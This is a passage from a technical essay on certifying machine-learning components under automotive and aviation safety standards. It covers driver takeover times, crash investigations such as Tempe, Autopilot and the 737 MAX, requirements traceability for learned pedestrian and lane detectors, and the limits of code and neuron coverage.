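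Several findings suggest that awareness returns more slowly. Distracted drivers are commonly given seven seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers given that long had low awareness of the situation. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a literature review by Banks, Shaw and Large, reports that drivers leaving partial automation can need 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. It also cites a finding that most errors occur in the seconds immediately after takeover. In the 18-scenario simulator study, the distance to the car ahead and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect how soon drivers reacted, but did affect how long they took to bring the situation under control.

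Liang and colleagues therefore split the time budget into the takeover time, which ends when the driver starts to steer or brake, and a buffer for everything the driver must do afterwards. In the studies they compared, researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds, so drivers needed most of the budget after they had started to steer or brake. In one study that compared four buffer lengths, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the study's preset limit.

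A longer time budget isn't always better, however. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, and the reviewers describe outcomes that improve with more time and then worsen. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and adjust the budget to match. Few researchers have tested this idea, and it would make the safety of the handover depend on another prediction.

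Takeover time is the wrong measure for a controllability argument. The controllability class refers to the share of people who avoid the harm, so an experiment supports it only if the researchers count how many people do so in the situation the engineers rated.

### Complacency as a hazard

People become less attentive when they watch for rare events for a long time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, applies this finding to drivers who supervise automation. A driver whose car stops at only half the stop signs will be ready to brake at each one, but Koopman finds it hard to believe that anyone will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row fails to stop at the thousandth.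 Supervisors who have stopped paying attention can take tens of seconds to regain awareness, while a situation can go from normal to fatal in far less time.

As developers reduce a learned component's error rate, the driver sees fewer errors and becomes worse at catching those that remain. The overall risk may still fall, but engineers can't estimate it by combining the new error rate with the share of drivers who caught errors in the older, less reliable version.

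Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that complacency doesn't fit the standard's definition of a hazard, which requires harm from malfunctioning behaviour. If a driver stops monitoring an automated steering function because it seems more capable than it is, engineers could treat this as foreseeable misuse, which ISO 26262 already requires them to mitigate. Salay and colleagues think this may be too simple, because normal use of automation, without any malfunction or misuse, can also erode drivers' skills and make them less able to respond. They recommend widening the definition to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle.

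Their criticism of the definition is sound, but the practical gap is now narrower because ISO 21448, the companion standard for functional insufficiencies, also covers foreseeable misuse. Loss of skill through ordinary use still has no obvious place in a controllability score. Engineers set that score during development, and drivers may no longer match it after a year with the car.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

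Regulators had to decide how long to give drivers of Level 3 cars, who are allowed to stop watching the road, to take over. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, and the automation keeps driving in the meantime. People often summarise this less precisely as giving the driver ten seconds to take over.

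The ten-second period has exceptions. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop in time if nobody responds. Ten seconds is therefore neither a guarantee to the driver nor an official estimate of how long people need to take over.

At 60 km/h, the regulation's original speed limit, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. At 130 km/h, which an amendment has allowed since 2023, it travels 361 metres. Mercedes-Benz obtained German approval for its Drive Pilot system in December 2021 at speeds up to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW introduced a 60 km/h system in 2024.

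Ten seconds is well above most mean takeover times in the experiments and in the middle of the range that researchers recommend, but much less than the 35 to 40 seconds that some drivers needed to steer steadily. The rule is still defensible because it doesn't rely entirely on the driver. If the driver is asleep or unconscious, the car will stop, which is dangerous on a motorway but much safer than continuing uncontrolled.

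The ten seconds start only when the automation detects that the driver needs to take over. It can detect a blocked sensor or the end of a mapped road. But if a trained model misses a pedestrian and reports a clear road, the car issues no request, and a driver who is legitimately watching a film has no time to respond. An assessor can therefore give some credit for the driver when the car detects and announces the problem, but not when a Level 3 car fails silently.

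### Tempe

The Uber crash that Sifakis cites was a silent failure of this kind, although the person behind the wheel was an employee whose job was to watch the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement at each change, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid unnecessary braking, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's automation was driving. An alarm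 sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to address their complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage.

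The car warned its operator too late for anyone to respond, and the company did little to make sure she was watching. An assessor who knew only that a trained operator sat at the controls might still have given the design considerable credit for having her there.

### Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot provides evidence on ordinary owners. In May 2016, a Model S driver died when his car, which was on Autopilot, drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway. Banks and colleagues cite the NTSB's finding that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. They criticise investigators who examine each subsystem separately, find that it worked, and attribute the accident to human error.

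NHTSA later examined the problem across the fleet in investigation EA22002. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency had enough data to determine how long the hazard was visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes and described Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged as too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

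In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. NHTSA later closed its original investigation and, on the same day, opened a new one into whether the update was adequate. It cited crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part.

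These figures show that a driver with five seconds and a clear view may still not react, which weakens any argument based on dividing the available time by an average reaction time. They don't measure what share of drivers would succeed, because crash reports seldom include successful interventions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An assumption about human reactions failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, even though the pilots were professionals and the system involved used no machine learning. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

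In its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee said Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, the middle of five failure classes, because it assumed the crew would recognise and counter the resulting movement. Boeing therefore did not have to perform the more rigorous failure analyses required for a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

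Boeing tested pilots in a simulator to support its classification. The NTSB noted in its September 2019 recommendations that Boeing had simulated the tail's movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real flights, the same false reading also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, and the crews had to work out what was wrong amid all of them. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, while one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

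On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had encountered the same fault and landed safely. Pilots could therefore control it, but not reliably enough to justify the rating. Boeing made this mistake in the aircraft's safety analysis, and DO-178 would not have exposed it because the software did what its requirements specified. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments take account of all the alerts a failure can produce. Tests of car drivers should likewise reproduce the whole failure, not just the swerve it causes.

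### Monitoring, limited conditions and automatic stops

Designers can reply that these cases show badly designed arrangements, and that they can still claim some safety credit for the driver if the car monitors attention, operates only in suitable conditions, and stops itself when nobody responds. Koopman recommends all three measures for Level 2. He also distinguishes limitations that an ordinary person can understand and prepare for from misbehaviour that is too fast for people to correct, such as a sudden violent swerve. He considers such misbehaviour a design defect, and thinks engineers should claim no credit for the driver in those cases.

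Driver monitoring has moved from sensors that detect force on the steering wheel to cameras that track the eyes and head. Owners defeated the older sensors by attaching objects to the wheel, and some have tried to fool cameras by wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the wheel. Koopman wants the car not only to sound an alarm but also to drive more cautiously when the driver is inattentive, stop safely if attention doesn't return, and prevent an impaired driver from engaging the automation.

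Even good monitoring is limited, because a camera can detect where people are looking but not what they expect to happen. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable car on a test track until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they trusted the car to deal with it. A success rate of 72% would put the fault in C3, the class that gives no credit. Engineers who want C2 for a similar failure would need to show that their design does much better.

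The monitoring in Regulation 157 is less demanding than this because Level 3 drivers don't have to supervise. The car must check that the driver is in the seat and belted, and must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. These checks can identify a driver who has fallen asleep. They support a claim that the driver will respond to a request to take over, but not that the driver knows what is on the road.

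Restricting the operating conditions is easier to defend. A system that works only in slow motorway traffic faces fewer kinds of hazard, and lower speeds reduce the severity of a crash and give the driver more time. Koopman doubts that a driver can judge when lane markings have become too faint or haze has become fog, so the car has to enforce the restriction itself. That enforcement may depend on a learned component, such as the perception software in the Qualcomm team's example, which mistook an ordinary road for a motorway.

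The automatic stop has the greatest effect, but engineers have to be careful about how much risk reduction they credit to it. Suppose 90% of drivers respond to a request and the car stops safely in 99% of the remaining cases. One request in a thousand then leads to an uncontrolled outcome if the failures are independent, but they may not be. A camera fault could both trigger the request and leave the car unable to find a safe place to stop, and heavy rain could impair the driver and the sensors together.

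Most of the improvement in that example comes from the stopping function, so that improvement can justify a lower ASIL for the automation as a whole only if the engineers develop the stopping function to a correspondingly high ASIL. The driver still contributes the 90%, which supports a C2 rating for failures the car announces in time, if a test with enough ordinary drivers confirms it. For failures the car doesn't notice, Sifakis is right to distrust a passive driver who must suddenly take over. The engineers should rate those failures C3 and find another safeguard.

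## Writing requirements for a component that learns from data

After setting the safety level, engineers have to write down what the component must do. Both standards call for starting with a requirement on the whole vehicle or aircraft and refining it in stages until a programmer can code it. Both also call for traceability, meaning documented links between the stages that an assessor can follow in either direction.

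### From safety goal to code

In 2012, when the first edition of ISO 26262 was new, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the supplier Bosch and the inspection company TÜV SÜD described the automotive chain in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. The chain starts with a safety goal, such as preventing unintended emergency braking. A functional safety concept sets out what the system must do to achieve the goal, and a technical safety concept sets out how hardware and software will do it. From these, engineers derive the software's safety requirements, then its architecture, individual units and finally code. Each stage may add detail to the one before but must not contradict it, and engineers check this by review, analysis or testing.

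DO-178 has a similar chain. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls this "requirement to line of code engineering practice".

Engineers use links between requirements and code to check that programmers have implemented every requirement and to find code that no requirement calls for, which might do something dangerous. When a test fails or a requirement changes, they follow the same links to find the lines they need to examine.

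### Pedestrian detection, stage by stage

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes the requirements for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads that exists only in a simulator. A radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify each one as a pedestrian or not. The network is a long series of simple calculations, and training sets the numbers, called weights, that they use.

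SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking when there isn't one, and wrote a network requirement for each. The network must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false detections from input that doesn't resemble its training data. The team then added numerical targets.

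| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% for pedestrians within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 m |
| False detections | At most 0.1% per image within 80 m |
| Consecutive images | In 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian within 80 m missed more than once |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second |

An assessor can test all of these targets. The one for consecutive images is stricter than the others suggest. If the network missed 7% of pedestrians at random in each image, only about 96% of five-image sequences would contain at most one miss, and the miss rate would have to fall to about 3% to meet the target. If the network missed the same people in every image, those people could appear in no more than 1% of sequences.

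At the next stage, the requirements can no longer be refined in the usual way. Engineers building a conventional detector would write low-level requirements about outlines, proportions and movement, and a programmer would implement them. For SMIRK, they instead assemble labelled images and train the network on them. Spanfelner and colleagues call the sample data only a "partial specification". Even thousands of hours of recorded driving cover a tiny part of what a car can encounter, and nothing specifies the correct output for the rest.

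Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret a neural network's weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. A developer could formally link every weight to every requirement, but those links would not help engineers find out why the network missed a pedestrian or show that it has learned nothing unwanted. An FAA research plan describes low-level traceability as neither appropriate nor feasible for many AI technologies.

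Salay and colleagues explain that retraining a network on slightly different data, or even on the same data, can produce very different weights, even if the network behaves much as before. Engineers therefore can't correct one mistake by retraining and assume that the rest of the component is unchanged, as they often can after editing a few lines of code.

Ordinary software checks can still show that programmers have correctly implemented the network's calculations and the training algorithm. But the same program could learn to recognise cats, so these checks provide very little evidence about whether it recognises pedestrians.

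### Whether recognition can be specified at all

Spanfelner and colleagues argue that every safety function depends on a model that connects its goal to something a sensor can measure. An airbag should open in an accident, but its sensor measures acceleration, so engineers treat a certain acceleration as a sign of an accident. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced that acceleration, so the software opened the airbag as specified, which led to an accident.

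The airbag model was too simple, but it defined a response to every acceleration, so engineers could examine it in advance and estimate how often it would be wrong. They have no such complete model for object recognition. Instead, they choose a general type of function, fit it to examples, and only then find out how it handles new cases. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line that fits a set of samples well although the true relationship is a sine wave, which no change to the line's slope or position can reproduce.

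They call such models "underspecified". Salay and colleagues go further and suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car operates in a human world, so it has to recognise human categories. They cite psychological evidence that rules can only partly define such categories and that people also need examples. If so, learning may be the only workable way to implement the function. They recommend that ISO 26262 require conventional programming where engineers can fully specify a function and relax the demand for a complete specification where they can't.

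The argument is stronger for recognising pedestrians than for defining them. A development team can decide in writing whether someone in a wheelchair, a person pushing a bicycle or a face on a poster counts as a pedestrian. People may disagree with the decisions, but annotators can follow them. But nobody has written a rule that says which of all possible camera images show a pedestrian, including images where the person is half hidden, carrying a mattress or lit only from behind.

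Without such a rule, engineers can still specify the range, speed, position error and permitted miss rate, as SMIRK's requirements do. But a miss rate applies to a whole collection of images and doesn't restrict which pedestrians the network may miss. If 5% of the pedestrians in a test set use wheelchairs, a network could miss all of them and still meet SMIRK's 7% limit. Borg and colleagues give fairness a high priority for SMIRK and address it mainly through requirements on the data.

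The difficulty of writing requirements also depends more on the component's function than on whether it uses learning. Collins Aerospace has developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed too much computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the network as doing the job of a known calculation, so engineers should be able to work out the right answer for any input. A pedestrian detector would have no such calculation to check against, even if programmers wrote it by hand. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) extends the point beyond perception, because autonomous systems pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. For example, an instruction to drive from York to London leaves details for the driver to fill in along the way.

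Engineers can check a trained component's measured performance against precise targets, so Sifakis's objection that there is nothing to check it against is too strong. But they can't check its individual decisions against the detailed low-level requirements that DO-178 expects.

### Deriving the numbers from the hazard

The targets also need justification. SMIRK's 93% accuracy target comes from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case for a machine-learning component. The team then checked the figure empirically, but one derived from the hazard would be more convincing. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed methods for writing such requirements and warned that traditional approaches may not apply well.

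Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempted a full derivation of safety requirements for a network that detects lane markings on a motorway. They started from the requirement that the car stay within its safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derived that the error in the car's estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images. They then set targets that a developer can use in training: at least 88.9% accuracy, more than 91% of real markings detected, and more than 99.5% of detections correct.

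The upper part of this chain is useful because it explains why the position error matters and how long the car can tolerate it. The lower part is less well supported. The researchers first calculated that the network could fail on at most 2.7% of images, an accuracy of 97.3%. They then lowered the target to 88.9%, citing protection from other parts of the system and the results of offline validation. The lower target allows four times as many errors, and the paper doesn't derive the size of the reduction. They also limit the mean squared position error to 0.66 metres, although a squared error has to be in square metres. A limit of 0.66 square metres permits a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the intended 0.66 metres.

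The case study links each numerical target to a hazard, but an assessor still has to check the reasoning behind every link. The targets also apply only under stated conditions. The researchers propose starting with one set of conditions, such as a sunny motorway, and adding others, such as rain, until the sets together cover the operational design domain.

### When a miss is not a fault

ISO 26262 attributes hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, which includes behaviour that departs from the design intent. If the intent is to detect pedestrians, every miss is a malfunction. But if the intent is what the requirements specify, SMIRK's network can miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and still work as designed. Engineers can then identify a fault only by measuring the miss rate over many images, not from a single miss.

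In conventional software, by contrast, a wrong output normally means that someone made a mistake in the code or the requirements. Spanfelner and colleagues explain that a software developer considers a program basically correct if it handles the sample data correctly, but for someone responsible for the safety goal, it may contain a systematic error because the samples were inadequate or the chosen type of function was wrong.

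Salay and colleagues prefer to keep the ordinary vocabulary of faults. They locate a learned component's faults in its training set, network layout or learning algorithm, and observe that these faults, like programming faults, cause wrong outputs for some inputs. They conclude that the standard's existing failure analysis still applies. This approach works when engineers can find a cause, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images. It is less helpful when the data and training were sound but some error remains because the network learned from a finite sample.

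Some errors also follow from a deliberate choice. A detector gives each object a score, and engineers decide how high the score must be before the car brakes. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more unnecessary braking. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but Spanfelner and colleagues argue that the trade-off never disappears. In SMIRK's hazard analysis, both can be fatal. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but cannot counteract unwanted braking. SMIRK's developers therefore had a safety reason to tolerate misses that a lower threshold would have prevented.

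A missed pedestrian thus fits better under functional insufficiency, the subject of the companion standard ISO 21448. Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover functional insufficiency too. They argued that if the standard excluded every function with an imperfect model of the world, it would have to exclude even airbags and would cover little.

When separate standards cover failures and functional insufficiencies, each team may leave a problem to the other. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) avoid this risk by recording functional insufficiencies in the documents that ISO 26262 already requires. Their example hazard report includes a motorway system that misreads lane markings because the pattern is new to it. The resulting safety goal is to prevent lane departure,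 as it would be for a broken steering controller.

### Partial specifications

Even if engineers can't write a complete rule for recognising pedestrians, they can write rules that every pedestrian satisfies. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. A developer can build this rule into the training process, check the finished network against it, or filter out detections of anything taller.

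The filter restores complete traceability for one small requirement, which an assessor can follow from the hazard of unnecessary braking to a few lines of code and a test. But rules like this mostly remove false detections. They can't recover a pedestrian the network has missed, because many things under nine feet tall are not pedestrians. A badly chosen rule could also create a hazard by rejecting a real person, such as a worker on a raised platform.

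### Requirements on the data

If the training set replaces a detailed specification, engineers can write requirements for the training set. Salay and colleagues want ISO 26262 to require a specification of the training data and a measure of how well the data cover the expected conditions. Radlak and colleagues show how this would fit into the software safety requirements, which would state how much data the team needs, which objects, places and weather it must include, and how annotators should label partly hidden objects. In their lane-detection example, two people independently label every image and a third labels a random 10%.

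They treat the collection and labelling of data as part of product development, with its own design, safety analysis and verification. This can expose mistakes that tests of the network would miss. In one of their invented examples, the second set of labels is just the first set shifted by a constant distance, so the two annotators' agreement isn't evidence that the labels are correct. After training, the team freezes the weights so that everyone tests and installs the same model.

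Data requirements restore a link between the operating conditions and the data the network learned from. If SMIRK missed people in wheelchairs, an investigator could check whether the requirements mentioned them, whether the images included them, and whether the annotators labelled them correctly. The link from the data to the network's behaviour is only statistical. Adding a thousand images of wheelchair users makes the network more likely to recognise the next wheelchair user it encounters, but doesn't guarantee it.

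Covering every combination of conditions also becomes unmanageable. Ten conditions with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, not counting differences in the pedestrian's appearance. Salay and colleagues therefore doubt that better training data alone can make the error rate low enough for a component with a high ASIL. Simulation can supply rare scenes easily, but Borg and colleagues found that their simulated images were particularly limited as examples of non-pedestrians. Real roads contain many objects that nobody has modelled in the simulator and that a network might mistake for a person.

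Even a small system requires considerable paperwork. SMIRK was designed for a minimal set of conditions, but its safety case needed the 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS prescribes. Industry reviewers formally inspected the software requirements and the data specification.

### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, combined these ideas into a complete development process in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. The process keeps the V model's descent from requirements and its return through testing, and adds a second V for learning, forming a W. The table also shows the traceability that each step restores.

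| Step | What the team does | Traceability it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Derives the component's requirements from those on the aircraft system | System requirements to component requirements |
| Data management | Collects, labels and processes data for training, validation and testing | Component requirements to data |
| Learning process management | Chooses performance measures, candidate models, a selection method and the training equipment | Component requirements to training decisions |
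| Model training | Trains the candidates and selects the best using the validation data | Data and decisions to one particular model |
| Learning process verification | Evaluates that model on the test data and studies its failures | Model back to performance requirements |
| Model implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer | Model to installed software |
| Inference model verification and integration | Checks speed, memory use and accuracy on the aircraft's computer | Installed software back to the model and its requirements |
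| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that the data match their requirements and that the team used them correctly | Data back to component requirements |
| Requirements verification | Tests the whole system | Finished system back to system requirements |

The trained model, at the middle of the W, is both the product of the learning process and an exact specification for the software on the aircraft. An engineer may not know why a weight has a particular value, but can check that the installed program uses it correctly. Much of DO-178's ordinary chain applies again from this point. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 follows a similar W and leaves DO-178C unchanged for the implementation stage.

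Teams usually train a model on powerful computers and then adapt it to limited hardware on board. This conversion needs particular care because small differences in the arithmetic can change the model's answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that engineers can establish that the installed model matches the trained one only by checking it after integration, not by checking individual pieces of software or hardware.

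The W-shaped process therefore lets an auditor identify the data, settings and training run that produced the version on the aircraft, and compare that version's performance with its requirements. The auditor still can't trace a requirement to particular weights or show that the network has learned nothing beyond what the requirements specify. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

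Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a report for the FAA, do without the prescribed chain and apply an approach called Overarching Properties to machine learning in aerospace. The developer argues that the specified behaviour is the right one, that the implementation achieves it, and that anything extra in the implementation is harmless. The last point has the same purpose as tracing code back to requirements. The developer no longer has to link every part of the network to a requirement, but must find another way to show that anything the network has learned beyond the requirements is safe.

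### End-to-end driving models

All these repairs depend on the pedestrian detector being a separate component with an output that engineers can measure. An end-to-end model instead turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Salay and colleagues discuss an early example from Nvidia, a network that learned to steer from raw camera images without separate stages for finding lanes or planning a path.

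Salay and colleagues advised in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end models and should allow machine learning only within individual components. The standard calls for a stable architecture of small parts, each with a clear purpose, so that people can understand the system and analyse it piece by piece. Researchers may find something like a pedestrian detector inside an end-to-end network, but it emerged during training and may change when the developer retrains the model. Salay and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that training an end-to-end model can in some cases need exponentially more data than training a system with a programmed architecture. Radlak and colleagues left end-to-end models out of their adaptation of ISO 26262.

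Carmakers deployed such components anyway. In early 2024, Tesla announced in its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving that a single end-to-end network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The same year, XPeng and Li Auto introduced systems in China that they described as end-to-end. These driver-assistance products left the driver responsible, so their makers could still claim some credit for human fallback.

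If a model outputs only driving commands, engineers can write requirements for how the car behaves, such as how closely it may approach a pedestrian, but they can't set a miss rate for detecting pedestrians. Some developers train the model to output the objects it detects as well, which gives engineers something to measure. However, a correct detection doesn't prove that the model used it to steer, so a requirement on detections may have little effect on the car's behaviour.

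Some designs in 2026 keep a conventional system alongside the learned one. In January, Nvidia presented driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that combines an end-to-end model with a separate, conventionally engineered safety system. Engineers can write detailed requirements for the safety system and trace its code to them, but they can specify the end-to-end model only through the car's behaviour.

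## Verifying a trained model by the prescribed techniques

Engineers have to show that the finished component meets its requirements. Both standards expect them to examine the software's internals as well as test its external behavior. ISO 26262 recommends methods for this in tables, while DO-178C sets objectives that the developer must satisfy.

### The software methods in ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, and its tables grade each method for each ASIL. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and a circle means there is no recommendation for or against the method. For ASIL C software, the table on error handling highly recommends graceful degradation, in which the system keeps part of its function after an error. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends running independent channels in parallel.

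Salay and colleagues counted 75 methods in the 2011 edition. Of these, 41 concern the software's architecture, which they assumed people would still program. The other 34 apply to individual units, the only place they would allow machine learning. They sorted those 34 into three groups.

| Group | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Works on a trained model as it stands | Testing values at the edges of the permitted range |
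| Adaptable | Works after some modification | A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together |
| Inapplicable | Makes sense only for written code | A rule against using one variable name for several purposes |

About 40% of the unit-level methods, or roughly 14 of the 34, did not apply. Most of the usable ones need only the component's inputs and outputs, so they work regardless of how it was built. A few involve its internals, such as injecting faults into a neural network by breaking links or changing weights at random.

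The usable methods among those the standard highly recommends are concentrated at the lower ASILs. A developer working to ASIL D, the most safety-critical level, therefore needs the most evidence but can use a smaller share of the highly recommended methods.

These percentages give every method equal weight, but losing a way to find unwanted behaviour is much more serious than losing a rule about confusing variable names, which does no harm because a network has none. The researchers also classified the methods themselves, and the proportions may differ for the 2018 edition. A longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), considers every requirement in Part 6, recommends changes where one doesn't fit, and looks for requirements that learned components need but the standard lacks.

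Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 specify the purpose of each method instead of its details. For example, the rule about variable names is meant to make programs easier to understand, so that people notice mistakes. The standard could instead require any accepted technique that increases clarity. This would also help developers who use functional or logic programming languages, because the current list favours languages such as C and Java. But somebody would still have to decide whether a new method achieves the purpose of the old one, which is especially hard for code coverage.

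### Objectives and code coverage in DO-178C

DO-178C has more objectives than DO-178B at Levels A to C, and slightly fewer at Level D. Several objectives concern structural coverage, which measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

| Software level | Objectives | Structural coverage the tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | As for Level B, plus MC/DC and a check of machine code that nobody can trace to the source code |
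| B | 69 | As for Level C, plus every outcome of every decision |
| C | 62 | Every statement, and the exchange of data and control between components |
| D | 26 | None |
| E | 0 | None |

Both extra objectives at Level A concern the code. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must also carry out more of the verification.

Engineers measure coverage after running tests derived from the requirements. If those tests never execute a line of code, a requirement or a test may be missing, or the line may do something nobody asked for.

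Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strictest of these measures. Suppose a program brakes if a pedestrian is in the lane (*A*) and the car is moving (*B*), or if the driver presses the pedal (*C*). The decision is (*A* and *B*) or *C*. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | *A* | *B* | *C* | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
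| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *A*, and the outcome changes, so *A* independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for *B*, and tests 3 and 4 for *C*.

Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the requirement said "and", so that the car brakes if any of the three conditions is true. The faulty program would pass test 1 and a test in which all three conditions are false, even though those two tests exercise both outcomes of the decision. It would fail test 2, because it would brake a moving car with no pedestrian in the lane. ISO 26262 also highly recommends MC/DC, but only at ASIL D.

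### Why one image can cover a whole network

A neuron in a typical network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x* values are the inputs, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. A programmer can write this calculation in a few lines, inside loops that repeat it for every neuron in every layer. The weights are stored as data.

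Processing a single image runs all those lines many times. It also exercises both outcomes of the few decisions in them, because each loop both continues and ends, and some of the sums are positive while others are negative. Each decision has only one condition, so in a straightforward implementation one image can satisfy even MC/DC. Any statements not executed are likely to be in the ordinary code around the network, such as the code that handles a missing image.

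Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. They conclude that developers can meet the coverage objectives for a network, but that doing so provides little information about the network. An engineer could replace every weight with a random number and still get full coverage from the same input, although the network would no longer recognise anything.

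In ordinary software, an unwanted function usually has its own lines of code, so a coverage report can expose it. But if a pedestrian detector has learned to miss people in wheelchairs, a coverage report can't expose the mistake because no line of code contains it.

### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore, which reported the experiment and introduced a tool for testing neural networks, proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. A related measure, boundary coverage, counts neurons whose outputs go outside their usual range during testing. Both measures treat neurons somewhat as conventional coverage treats program statements.

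The analogy between statements and neurons is weak because a programmer can explain the purpose of a statement but usually not that of a neuron. If the tests never execute a statement, an engineer can read it and work out which requirement it serves. But an engineer who finds a neuron that the tests never activate learns only that some other image might activate it.

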